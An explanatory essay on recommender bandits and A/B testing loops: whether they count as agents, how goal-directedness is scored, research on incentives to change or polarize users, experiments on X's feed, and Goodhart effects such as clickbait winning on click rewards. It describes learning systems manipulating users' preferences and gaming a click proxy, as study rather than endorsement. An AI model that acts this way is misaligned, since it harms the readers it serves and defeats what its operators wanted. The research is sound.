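$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid x)\big] - \log\tfrac{1}{k}, \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid x) \propto e^{\beta\,\bar r(x,a)}.$$

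Here $\bar r(x,a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ in context $x$, and the average is over the system's actual choices. The model $\pi_\beta$ gives better actions higher probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it favors them. At $\beta = 0$ it predicts random choices, and as $\beta$ grows it predicts the best action almost every time. The formula uses the best-fitting $\beta$, so even a system that pursues a goal poorly can count as somewhat goal-directed.

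On the two-article site, a bandit with 20% exploration shows young readers sports, the better article, 90% of the time. The best $\beta$ predicts these probabilities, so the average log probability is $0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 = -0.33$. Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The score is the difference, 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two actions.

For the whole site, a single $\beta$ has to fit both groups. The gap between articles is 6 points for young readers and 3 for older ones, so the model predicts more mistakes with older readers. Epsilon-greedy makes equally many mistakes with both groups, and this mismatch lowers the score to 0.34. The table compares epsilon-greedy with the other policies before and just after readers' tastes reverse.

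| Policy | Before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, frozen | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Same policy with 20% exploration | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Sports for everyone | 0.05 | −0.05 |

MacDermott and colleagues suggest the minus signs as an optional adjustment for policies that do worse than chance. Without them, the frozen policy would score 0.69 both before and after the reversal, because a policy that reliably picks the worst article is as predictable as one that reliably picks the best.

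The frozen policy scores twice as high as the bandit, although only the bandit will recover. Exploration lowers the bandit's score by making its choices less predictable. MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulated world where the system had to reach a goal next to a cliff. As they raised the share of random actions from 10% to 90%, the score fell toward zero. The score measures how well a goal explains behavior under current conditions, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that it can change when conditions do. They suggest that measuring behavior after interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help separate true goals from accidental ones.

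The "sports for everyone" policy scores low when the goal is clicks, but it scores the full 0.69 when the goal is to show sports as often as possible. Every policy that never varies its choices gets the maximum score for some goal defined over its own actions, so a maximum score means little unless the goal concerns the effects of those actions, such as what readers do.

The same formula applies to a platform's decision to ship or drop a change. If the test has 80% power, the platform makes the better choice 80% of the time when the improvement is the size the test was built to detect, which gives a score of 0.19.

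### Degrees of agency and frames

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, rather than drawing a sharp line between agents and other systems: the system works out for itself how to reach a goal, affects the world without a human in between, acts as if designed to achieve a measurable objective, and plans over the long term.

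MSN's bandit had the first three characteristics to a large degree. Engineers set a reward for clicks without specifying which articles each reader should see, and new models went live without anyone's approval. Its freedom was limited, since editors chose the articles and could lock one in place, and it did no long-term planning. An A/B testing platform affects users less directly than the bandit did if people decide what to ship, but just as directly if it ships changes automatically. If the software also plans a series of tests, as Kuaishou's A/B Agent does when it refines a strategy over several rounds, the platform does some long-term planning too.

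Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no system is an agent or a non-agent in itself. They start from four common conditions for agency and argue that each one depends on a choice by the observer:

- An agent has a boundary, but the observer decides where to draw it. For the news site it could go around the server, the server and its learner, or the whole company.
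- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal analysis finds one depends on which variables the analyst includes, as Kenton and colleagues also point out.
- An agent has a goal. Since any behavior fits some goal, the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- An agent adapts. The served policy shows different articles to different readers, which is adaptation in one sense. In another sense it never adapts, because the same reader always gets the same article.

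This explains much of the disagreement over bandits, but some answers are still better than others. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive power as one possible basis. A boundary around the server is enough for a question about one page view, but predicting what readers will see next month requires a boundary that includes the learner.

The table applies each account to four systems.

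| Account | Frozen served policy | Live bandit | Platform where people decide | Platform that ships automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | No, unless its training counts | Yes | Yes, with its staff | Yes, if proposals keep coming |
| Butlin | No | Generally no | Yes, with its staff | Perhaps, if its metric covers repeat visits |
| Burr and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes, if it learns from past tests |
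| *Agency as a functional kind* | Yes, if it predicts clicks | Probably | Yes, with its staff | Probably |
| Orseau and colleagues | Depends on its size | Borderline if its code is simple | Yes, with its staff | Borderline |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.19 for a good idea, if staff follow the test | 0.19 for a good idea |
| Chan and colleagues | Some agency | Some agency | Less, since people intervene | More, especially if it plans tests |
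| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

Only Butlin discusses bandit problems as a test case, so most of these verdicts come from applying general definitions. The live bandit is the hardest to classify, and the main question is whether an agent must consider how its actions change what comes next. The platform where people decide is easier to classify because most of its agency comes from the people.

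### Thermostats

One objection to thin definitions of agency is that they also count thermostats as agents. A thermostat senses the temperature, acts on it and brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. If a bandit is an agent because it returns to a high click rate after a disturbance, a thermostat might seem to be one for the same reason.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently, which can separate a thermostat from a bandit. Suppose an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler. When the room drops below 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the machine on and keeps it running as the room gets colder. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but the thermostat alone isn't. A bandit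 controlling the same switch could use the temperature as its context and receive a reward for being close to 20 degrees a minute later. After some minutes with low reward, it would change its own rule and learn to switch the machine on when the room is too warm.

Other accounts put thermostats and bandits closer together. Butlin counts neither as an agent, although bandits meet Dretske's condition and thermostats fail it because they don't learn. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". A simple bandit is in much the same position. Abel and colleagues add that even a broken thermostat could count as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees if it is stuck at that setting.

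A bandit also has more options and a wider reach than a thermostat. *Agency from a causal perspective* treats both as matters of degree, and notes that a thermostat can only choose a heater's output, while people can choose among a great many actions. On that scale, a bandit choosing among thirty articles has only slightly more freedom than a thermostat. It has far more influence if tens of millions of people read the page, but a thermostat would not become more goal-directed if it heated a building for that many people. Options and reach affect how much a system matters, but only the bandit's ability to learn makes it a better candidate for agency than a thermostat.

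### Whether the goals belong to the staff

People choose the metric that a bandit or a platform optimizes, so someone might say that it has no goals of its own. Burr and colleagues agree that the designer sets the agent's utility function, which usually reflects the developer's aims, such as raising a company's revenue. They still call the program an agent because it decides which action will serve the goal.

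A bandit can be compared with an employee, since somebody else sets the target for both. Economists call the person who delegates a task the *principal* and the one who carries it out, with different information and incentives, the *agent*. Chan and colleagues apply these terms to software, with people as the principals. A salesperson on commission works toward a target set by a manager, and we would still say that the salesperson is trying to make the sales.

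The staff's goal and the bandit's goal can be hard to tell apart while the system works as intended. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a final result only through an intermediate step, the system is at least as goal-directed toward the step as toward the result. If showing an article brings in revenue only by attracting clicks, a policy will appear at least as goal-directed toward clicks as toward revenue.

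When clicks stop bringing in money, as in the earlier case, the bandit keeps optimizing for clicks while the staff look for a different metric. This is a reason to say that the bandit has a goal distinct from theirs, even though it came from them. On a platform where people decide what to ship, the metric is only evidence that they use in pursuing their own goals, so the objection is largely right. A platform that ships automatically is more like the bandit, because it keeps selecting for the old metric until someone steps in.

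Calling these loops agents does not take responsibility away from the staff. Chan and colleagues consider the worry that talk of software agents distracts from human responsibility. They argue that people can be held responsible for the agents they use, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

### Whether a company and its platform form one agent

The staff and the platform might also form a single agent. In their example of a person and a robot who share the same goal, Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns all the decisions to one agent. They regard this as an error and hope to correct it in later work. For the news site, the procedure would merge the staff with the platform if both valued clicks for their own sake, even if the staff also cared about costs or the site's reputation. It would find two agents if they shared no such goal, for example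 if the staff valued clicks only as a source of revenue.

Sharing a goal may not be enough. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, suggests that systems become more like agents as they develop better ways of keeping their representations consistent and their behavior unified in purpose. Companies differ a great deal in this respect. A decision metric that every team must use makes a company more unified, as do compulsory guardrails like Spotify's, which prevent one team from improving its own numbers by worsening another's. Kuaishou's system rejects many proposals because they would change settings that another experiment is using, which also keeps parts of the product from working against each other.

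A company doesn't have to keep the same metric forever to count as one agent. Orseau and colleagues show that a system can switch goals and still fit the description of an agent, as long as the switches are rare. Teams that pursue conflicting goals at the same time are a bigger problem. Suppose one team tests more notifications because they bring people back to the site, while another tests fewer because too many notifications make people unsubscribe. Each team may reliably improve its own metric, but the number of notifications could go up and down for years. An observer would predict that number better by treating the teams as two agents than by treating the company as one.

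## Whether these loops have an incentive to change their users

A bandit or A/B testing platform selects for a metric that depends on what people do, whether or not it counts as an agent. A site can raise its click rate by learning what its readers like and showing them that, or by changing its readers so that they click more. Publishers expect their software to do the first, and some researchers worry that it also does the second.

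### Russell's argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known case for this worry in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). It concerns the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. These algorithms maximize clicks.
2. An algorithm gets more clicks from people whose clicks it can predict.
3. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.
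4. What people see on a site can make their views more extreme.
5. An algorithm that maximizes a reward learns to change its environment, which here includes the user's mind, in whatever way raises the reward.
6. Therefore, these algorithms learn to make people's views more extreme.

Premise 2 makes sense for readers with strong, known favorites. If a reader will click exactly one of ten articles, the site gets a click on every visit if it can predict which, but on only one visit in ten if it picks at random. The premise doesn't apply to every predictable reader, because one who never clicks anything is perfectly predictable and brings in no clicks.

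In the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change its users' preferences but doubts that current ones do. People are hard to change, so the gain from changing them would probably be too small to detect against random noise and the much larger gain from showing them what they already like. zdgroff also distinguishes preferences from information, since someone who discovers a new video channel may click on its videos for months without any change in what they want.

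One commenter offers a simpler explanation, that click-maximizing algorithms show extreme content because people click on it right away. On this account, seeing the content makes some people more extreme, but the algorithm doesn't select it for that effect.

### Clicks that a one-step learner doesn't count

Premise 5 also doesn't hold for every learner. Suppose the news site can fill its top slot with either a measured article or a partisan one. New readers click measured articles 10% of the time and partisan ones 6%. Once they have seen a partisan article, they click partisan ones 20% of the time and measured ones still 10%. Each reader visits ten times.

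| Shown on every visit | Clicks on first visit | Clicks on each later visit | Total per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured articles | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Partisan articles | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.86 |

A learner that adds up all ten visits will favor partisan articles. A *one-step learner* credits each action only with the reward that follows at once, so for a new reader it compares 10% with 6% and shows the measured article. (Butlin's condition for agency turns on the same point.)

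Contextual bandits are normally one-step learners, so Russell's argument doesn't apply to them as it stands, but they may still change their readers.

### Changing readers as a side effect

If the site runs a one-step bandit with 20% exploration, it shows a new reader the partisan article on one visit in ten, purely to gather data. After ten visits, about 65% of readers have seen at least one partisan article, and their tastes have permanently changed.

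If the context includes each reader's history, the bandit notices that these readers now prefer partisan articles and gives them more. If the context leaves out history, the result is worse. After four visits, about 34% of readers have changed, and the average click rate for partisan articles is

$$0.34 \times 20\% + 0.66 \times 6\% \approx 10.8\%.$$

That is higher than the 10% for measured articles, so a bandit that relies on recent data switches everyone to partisan articles, including new readers who prefer measured ones. Exploration changed some readers, and the bandit's adaptation to them changed the rest, even though the bandit never credited an article with a later click.

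In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) define one way to tell whether a system changes people for the sake of the reward. They compare the policy the system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system exploits what they call *user tampering*.

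In the example, the learner that counts all ten visits meets this definition. If partisan articles had no lasting effect, they would bring in 0.6 clicks per reader instead of 1.86, and the learner would show measured articles. But the one-step bandit meets the definition too, because without the effect it would have shown partisan articles only during exploration. The definition therefore covers systems that take advantage of a change in their users, whether or not anything selected those systems for causing the change. Such selection requires a process that credits the early article with the later clicks.

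### Changing a reader before the click

A one-step learner has an incentive to change readers if the change happens fast enough. A headline that makes a reader angry may get a click within seconds, and the learner credits that click fully to the headline. On MSN, the Decision Service waited ten minutes for a click, so any effect on the reader that led to a click in that time could count.

One proposed safeguard is to train a recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, not on real clicks. The recommender then seems to have nothing to gain by influencing the real person. Kenton and colleagues examine this proposal with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. The graph contains a person's initial opinion, the recommended content, the person's opinion after seeing it, and the predicted clicks.

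Whether the safeguard works depends on where the user model comes from. Engineers commonly fit such models to the clicks of past users. If people reacted differently to what they saw, their clicks would change, and so would the model and the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a recommender influences people in a goal-directed way, since it adapts to how they respond to influence. Engineers could avoid the problem by building the user model in a way that doesn't depend on those responses. A contextual bandit lacks this protection because its click model is fitted directly to the log.

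### Incentives that are present but hidden

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies what keeps a learner from acting on later rewards, and how easily that protection fails. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behavior. A news site can cause it by changing what a given reader clicks, as in the example above, or by changing which readers come. If older readers left the two-article site, the average click rate would rise from 9% to 10%, although the site would lose 44% of its clicks.

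Such shifts aren't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. The concern is with shifts that raise the measured performance in a way the designers didn't intend. Krueger and colleagues use four terms for a learner's relation to such an opportunity:

- An incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's measured performance.
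- It is *revealed* to a learner that would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is *hidden* if the learner would not, even with unlimited capacity and training.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

On the site with partisan articles, there is an incentive to change readers, since changing them would nearly double the clicks per reader. One-step credit assignment hides this incentive from the learner. Even if the incentive were revealed, a learner might still not pursue it, for example because it has too little data to find the pattern.

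Hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding the behavior, because the behavior can still happen by accident. Hiding the incentive also gives the learner no incentive to keep people's preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

To find out which methods keep the incentive hidden, Krueger and colleagues built a very small test. A learner plays the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect, but its opponent is its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

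| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating in the current round. But cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round and one that always defects averages −1/2. For the news site, cooperating would mean showing an article that gets fewer clicks today but makes the reader click more tomorrow.

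If a learner multiplies next-round rewards by a discount $\gamma$, cooperating is worthwhile when $\gamma > 1/2$. Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma = 0$, which makes the learner one-step, so it should defect. A learner fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Ordinary one-step learners almost never cooperated, so they passed.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, called *population-based training*, around the same learners. It runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the one-step rule stayed the same. With a large population and short intervals, the learners often cooperated.

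The payoffs explain why. Consider a learner that cooperates with a fixed probability $p$. Its average reward in any round is

$$p - \tfrac12 p - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12(p-1),$$

where the first $p$ comes from having cooperated in the round before and the $-\tfrac12 p$ is the cost of cooperating in this one. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. The outer loop therefore copies the first and discards the second. Within each learner, the one-step rule sees only the cost and lowers $p$. The two loops use the same rewards but push in opposite directions, and the outer one can win.

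The outer loop didn't need to add up rewards over time. It scored each learner only on the last round of an interval, but that reward depended partly on the learner's move in the round before. A learner that switches to defecting earns 1/2 for one round, because it cooperated in the round before, and −1/2 from then on.

A second test is closer to Russell's idea of making people predictable. The learner predicts two random quantities, each zero on average. If it guesses too high on one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary learners did not guess too high, but learners trained with population-based training often did, which made their next prediction easier.

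### A one-step learner that cooperated anyway

Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with no outer loop. They set $\gamma = 0$, which reduces Q-learning to a running average of each action's immediate reward, and had the learner explore on 10% of rounds. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

The cause is a correlation between successive moves in the learner's records. The learner usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. The average rewards therefore make cooperation look about as good as defection, although defecting would have earned a higher reward in every round.

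This failure is less common than the first five runs suggest. In a larger set, the learner mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. To cooperate, it also needed a special start, with an invented memory of a bad round of defection and a first round that followed cooperation. Without these, it always learned to defect. Once cooperation took hold, though, it could last through runs of 50,000 rounds.

A contextual bandit could make the same mistake if its context left out something its past actions had changed. Inverse propensity scoring would correct the mistake in this game, because both estimates would then cover the same rounds on average, and defection would come out ahead by 1/2. A bandit that logs and uses its propensities is therefore safer here than one that takes simple averages.

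### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a recommender for a site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network picks the top article by predicting what this type of user will click. Users of that type then become more interested in the article's topic, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the topic already interested them.

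The simulation compared 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which selected them for accurate predictions. With this training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and by more, and the mix of users changed sooner. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

More accurate recommenders might change their users more for reasons unrelated to the incentive, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy, and more above it. They take this to mean that only fairly strong predictors can detect the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

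The users in this simulation are programmed to change, so it can't show how much real readers would change. The result also holds only if the audience begins with a roughly even mix of types and that mix changes faster than people's interests do.

A remedy called *context swapping* worked well in the two small tests. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so when a learner gives up immediate reward, the benefit goes to whichever learner comes next and the first gains no advantage over the others. In the recommender simulation, swapping made no noticeable difference to the shift that population-based training caused. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this setting because the audiences become more different over time, so the best recommendation for one is no longer the best for another.

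### An A/B testing platform as an outer loop

Many companies already run a slow outer loop around their learners when they A/B test a new ranking system or bandit setting, as MSN did before it adopted the Decision Service. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the same practice at Facebook, where engineers without a good offline method would have to run many A/B tests to search for the best model and settings. Krueger and colleagues don't discuss experimentation platforms, so the claim that A/B tests could reveal hidden incentives is an inference from their results.

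The inference requires that users stay in one group during a test and that the metric include visits after the first. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the first condition matters. Suppose version C of a site always cooperates and version D always defects. A company can assign each user to one version for the whole test, or it can choose a version at random on every visit. In the second case, half the visits to each version follow a visit to C. Leaving aside the very first visit, the averages are:

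| Assignment | Version C | Version D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| By user | 0 | −1/2 | C |
| By visit | −1/2 | 0 | D |

The rewards are the same in both cases, but the method of assignment reverses the result. When users stay with one version, that version gets the benefit of having changed them. If the software instead reassigns users on every visit, the two versions share the benefit, but only C bears the loss from producing it. Assignment by visit is effectively a form of context swapping, but companies usually assign by user.

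Assigning versions by visit doesn't always hide the incentive. On the site with measured and partisan articles, reading partisan articles makes people click more on partisan articles only, so the extra clicks go mostly to the version that caused them. Over ten visits with random assignment on each, the partisan version has a click rate of about 17% and the measured version 10%. With assignment by user, the rates are 18.6% and 10%, so the company would choose the partisan version either way.

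Short tests considerably weaken selection for versions that change their users. Suppose a new version starts with a click rate of 8%, against 10% for the current one, and that daily use of it raises a reader's click rate by 0.1 percentage points each day. After two weeks its average is 8.65%, and the company drops it. The test would have to run for 42 days for the new version's average to exceed 10%. Most slow changes in people's tastes would therefore not help a version win a typical test. Faster changes, such as a habit of opening the app or a decision to follow certain accounts, could help it within two weeks. A company that adopts longer-term metrics to avoid shipping clickbait also increases how much a version benefits from changing its users.

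The number of versions also matters. Population-based training needed large populations and frequent copying before learners cooperated, while an A/B test typically compares two versions and takes a week or more. Running thousands of tests a year partly makes up for this, but few of those tests involve changes that affect people's tastes, and random noise hides many of the small gains. A large platform that assigns by user probably selects for some changes in its users, though much less strongly than the simulations do.

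### Learners with a longer horizon

Some learners count later rewards by design. Standard bandit models assume that a user keeps coming back whatever the site shows, as Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*. In their model, each piece of content brings in some revenue and gives the user a good or bad experience. The sum of these experiences determines how likely the user is to continue, so the platform's best policy may be to show content that earns less now but keeps the user satisfied.

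A longer horizon can therefore benefit users. In one of their examples, when users become less likely to return after leaving, the best policy prioritizes satisfaction so much more that people use the app more overall. The same horizon also rewards less welcome ways of influencing people.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a one-step recommender with a long-horizon one on simulated users. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle. Users whose preferences lie in two parts of the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender gets more engagement from users whose preferences move there. The simulation therefore assumes Russell's premise about predictable people.

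The long-horizon recommender moved users away from their starting preferences and concentrated their preferences in one region. The one-step recommender had a similar but much weaker effect. Carroll and colleagues also scored the items users chose by the preferences those users started with and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences under random recommendations |
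|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the one-step system, but its users ended up choosing things that their earlier selves would have found worthless. In the third row, the training objective also includes the two other scores. This reduced engagement by 30% and kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon learner would act on the incentive, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about real sites.

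Kasirzadeh and Evans tried something similar with political news. Their recommender suggests 30 articles in turn to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking left-wing articles 40% of the time and the others 10%. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes users more partisan, which raises their click rate for their own side's articles to as much as 75%. The researchers took this effect, in simplified form, from studies of polarization on social media.

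Q-learning found a three-stage strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed articles from the user's own side. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, but not on centrists, since it couldn't polarize them.

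Each opposing article shown to the strongly left-wing user loses about 0.3 clicks, so showing them for a quarter of the sequence loses a little over 2. If the user's click rate then rose to the cap, the last 15 recommendations would bring in about 5 extra clicks. A one-step learner would count the lost clicks but not the later gain.

The polarizing strategy earned only a little more total reward than a much simpler bandit-like baseline, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the source that had done best. This partly supports zdgroff's doubt, because a small advantage would be hard to detect in the noisy data of a real site. However, Q-learning arrived at the polarizing strategy every time the researchers retrained it, so a learner with enough clean data may find such a strategy even when its advantage is small.

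### Facebook's notifications

Long-horizon learning is also in commercial use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls Facebook's Horizon the clearest public account of what such a system contains. Facebook had been choosing which push notifications to send by predicting clicks and other interactions. According to Gauci and colleagues, these predictions missed a notification's long-term value and the difference it made compared with sending nothing.

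The new system used a *deep Q-network*, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. It compared $Q(\text{send})$ with $Q(\text{drop})$ for each possible notification and sent the notification if the difference was large enough. It was rewarded for people's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification. Facebook retrained it daily on data from the people it served, with some exploration. In an A/B test, it performed about as well as the old system at first and then better, and Facebook adopted it for certain types of notification.

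Before training, a diagnostic tool in Horizon checks whether a problem needs a long horizon. It looks for a feature of the situation that the system's actions influence and that helps predict rewards. If no feature predicts rewards, engineers can treat the problem as a simple bandit. If the feature describes a user, passing the check means that the system can gain by changing that user. A company therefore has a reason to replace a bandit with a long-horizon learner exactly when there is an incentive to change users.

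The changes may be ordinary, such as a person paying more attention to notifications because they get fewer but better ones. Facebook reported more activity and more meaningful interactions, but that isn't enough to tell whether anyone's preferences changed. As a commenter on zdgroff's post observed, it is also unclear whether a one-step bandit could have done as well, since Facebook compared its system with the older prediction models.

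### Evidence from real users

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) review research on recommenders in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* and describe the evidence for these effects as mixed, partly because almost every study defines them differently. Randomized experiments give clearer answers, but most concern large social networks, whose ranking systems are far more complex than a bandit.

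One such experiment compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that the ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. This is evidence about what an engagement metric selects, and only indirectly about whether people change over time.

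An earlier experiment with Meta looked for lasting changes in users' political attitudes. Switching off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on them, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right*. But the participants had already used the algorithm for years. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that the researchers couldn't tell whether it had shaped the participants' views before the experiment began.

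The strongest evidence so far comes from an experiment that avoids this problem by also switching an algorithm on. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some of the 4,965 participants had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching in either direction.

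People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects on political opinions ranged from about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*). A shift of 0.1 is small, moving someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, but it took only seven weeks.

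Switching the algorithm off had little effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following them afterward, so their chronological feeds still showed the activists' posts. This may help explain Meta's null result. It is also a problem for any company that tries to measure an algorithm's influence by turning it off, because the comparison group is still affected by earlier use.

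The experiment supports Russell's premise that what people see can change their political views, but it found no effect on which party they identified with. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than deeper identities, which might take much longer to change. Some of the effect could come from new information rather than new preferences, since people who follow different accounts learn about different things.

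None of this shows that X's algorithm promoted these posts because of their effect on users. The same shift would occur if conservative activists got more clicks that day. The commenter who proposed this simpler explanation also suggested testing it by having a recommender choose between an article that is likely to be clicked and one that is less likely to be clicked but polarizes the people who click it. A one-step learner should choose the first. If a system kept choosing the second for people who had not yet seen either, and stopped when the article no longer polarized anyone, the likely reason for its choice would be the later clicks from polarized readers.

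## How a bandit's reward comes apart from what was wanted

A bandit that does not change its readers' tastes can still serve them badly, because it learns from clicks and the publisher usually wants more than clicks. Suppose the news site has two articles for its top slot, an ordinary one and a clickbait one whose headline oversells it.

| Article | Readers who click | Satisfied, of those who click | Satisfied, of all visits |
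|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Clickbait | 14% | 30% | 4.2% |

The log contains only clicks, so the bandit shifts traffic to the clickbait. Ignoring the traffic used for exploration, clicks rise by 40%, while satisfied visits fall from 8% to 4.2%. The bandit's estimates of click rates are accurate, and more traffic would only make them more accurate.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote its popular form as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, was narrower. He said that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a *Goodhart effect* as a case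 where optimization causes the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four variants, all of which can occur on a news page.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so an option that scores very high on the proxy probably has a large positive error. Suppose half the variance in click rate comes from how interesting the stories are and half from accidents such as a striking photo, both normally distributed. If the top article is 4 points above average in click rate, then on average only 2 of those points come from the story. The article is still the best choice, but its click rate overstates how interesting it is.

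*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because a Bayesian estimate can allow for the expected error. That correction works less well if a few headlines get far more clicks than their stories merit, since the top article then owes its place almost entirely to its headline. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how common such extreme errors are. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful.

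*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches a region where the past relationship between the reward and the goal no longer holds. Suppose the site's past articles all had click rates between 5% and 12%, and within this range the articles with more clicks also satisfied more readers. An analyst would reasonably choose clicks as the reward. But if most articles with click rates above 12% are clickbait, the relationship reverses for the articles the bandit ends up choosing. The analyst couldn't have learned this from the past data, because it contained no such articles.

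In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind. On a news page, interest in a story leads people to click on it and to be satisfied with it. If the bandit can also choose the size of the picture, it may learn that big pictures get more clicks, although they don't make the story better.

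*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras until people started breeding them. Similarly, writers who know that the top slot goes to the article with the most clicks can change their headlines to get more clicks.

The variants often occur together. The clickbait article in the example could be both adversarial, because someone wrote it to win the slot, and extremal, because the data contained nothing like it when the site chose its reward.

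### Choosing the reward and when to record it

Microsoft warned customers of its Personalizer service that rewarding clicks would make the service seek clicks "at the expense of everything else". Rewarding the percentage of a video watched will probably favor short videos, because a one-minute clip watched for 54 seconds earns 0.9, while a twenty-minute documentary watched for ten minutes earns 0.5. Rewarding shares can promote inflammatory posts, because these tend to provoke a lot of engagement.

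How long the system waits for a reward also matters. According to Microsoft, Personalizer logged rewards that arrived late but didn't learn from them. Suppose a site rewards the bandit when a reader finishes an article, and the system waits ten minutes for that reward. An essay that takes fifteen minutes to read would always earn the default reward of 0, even if every reader finished it.

### Errors in the log

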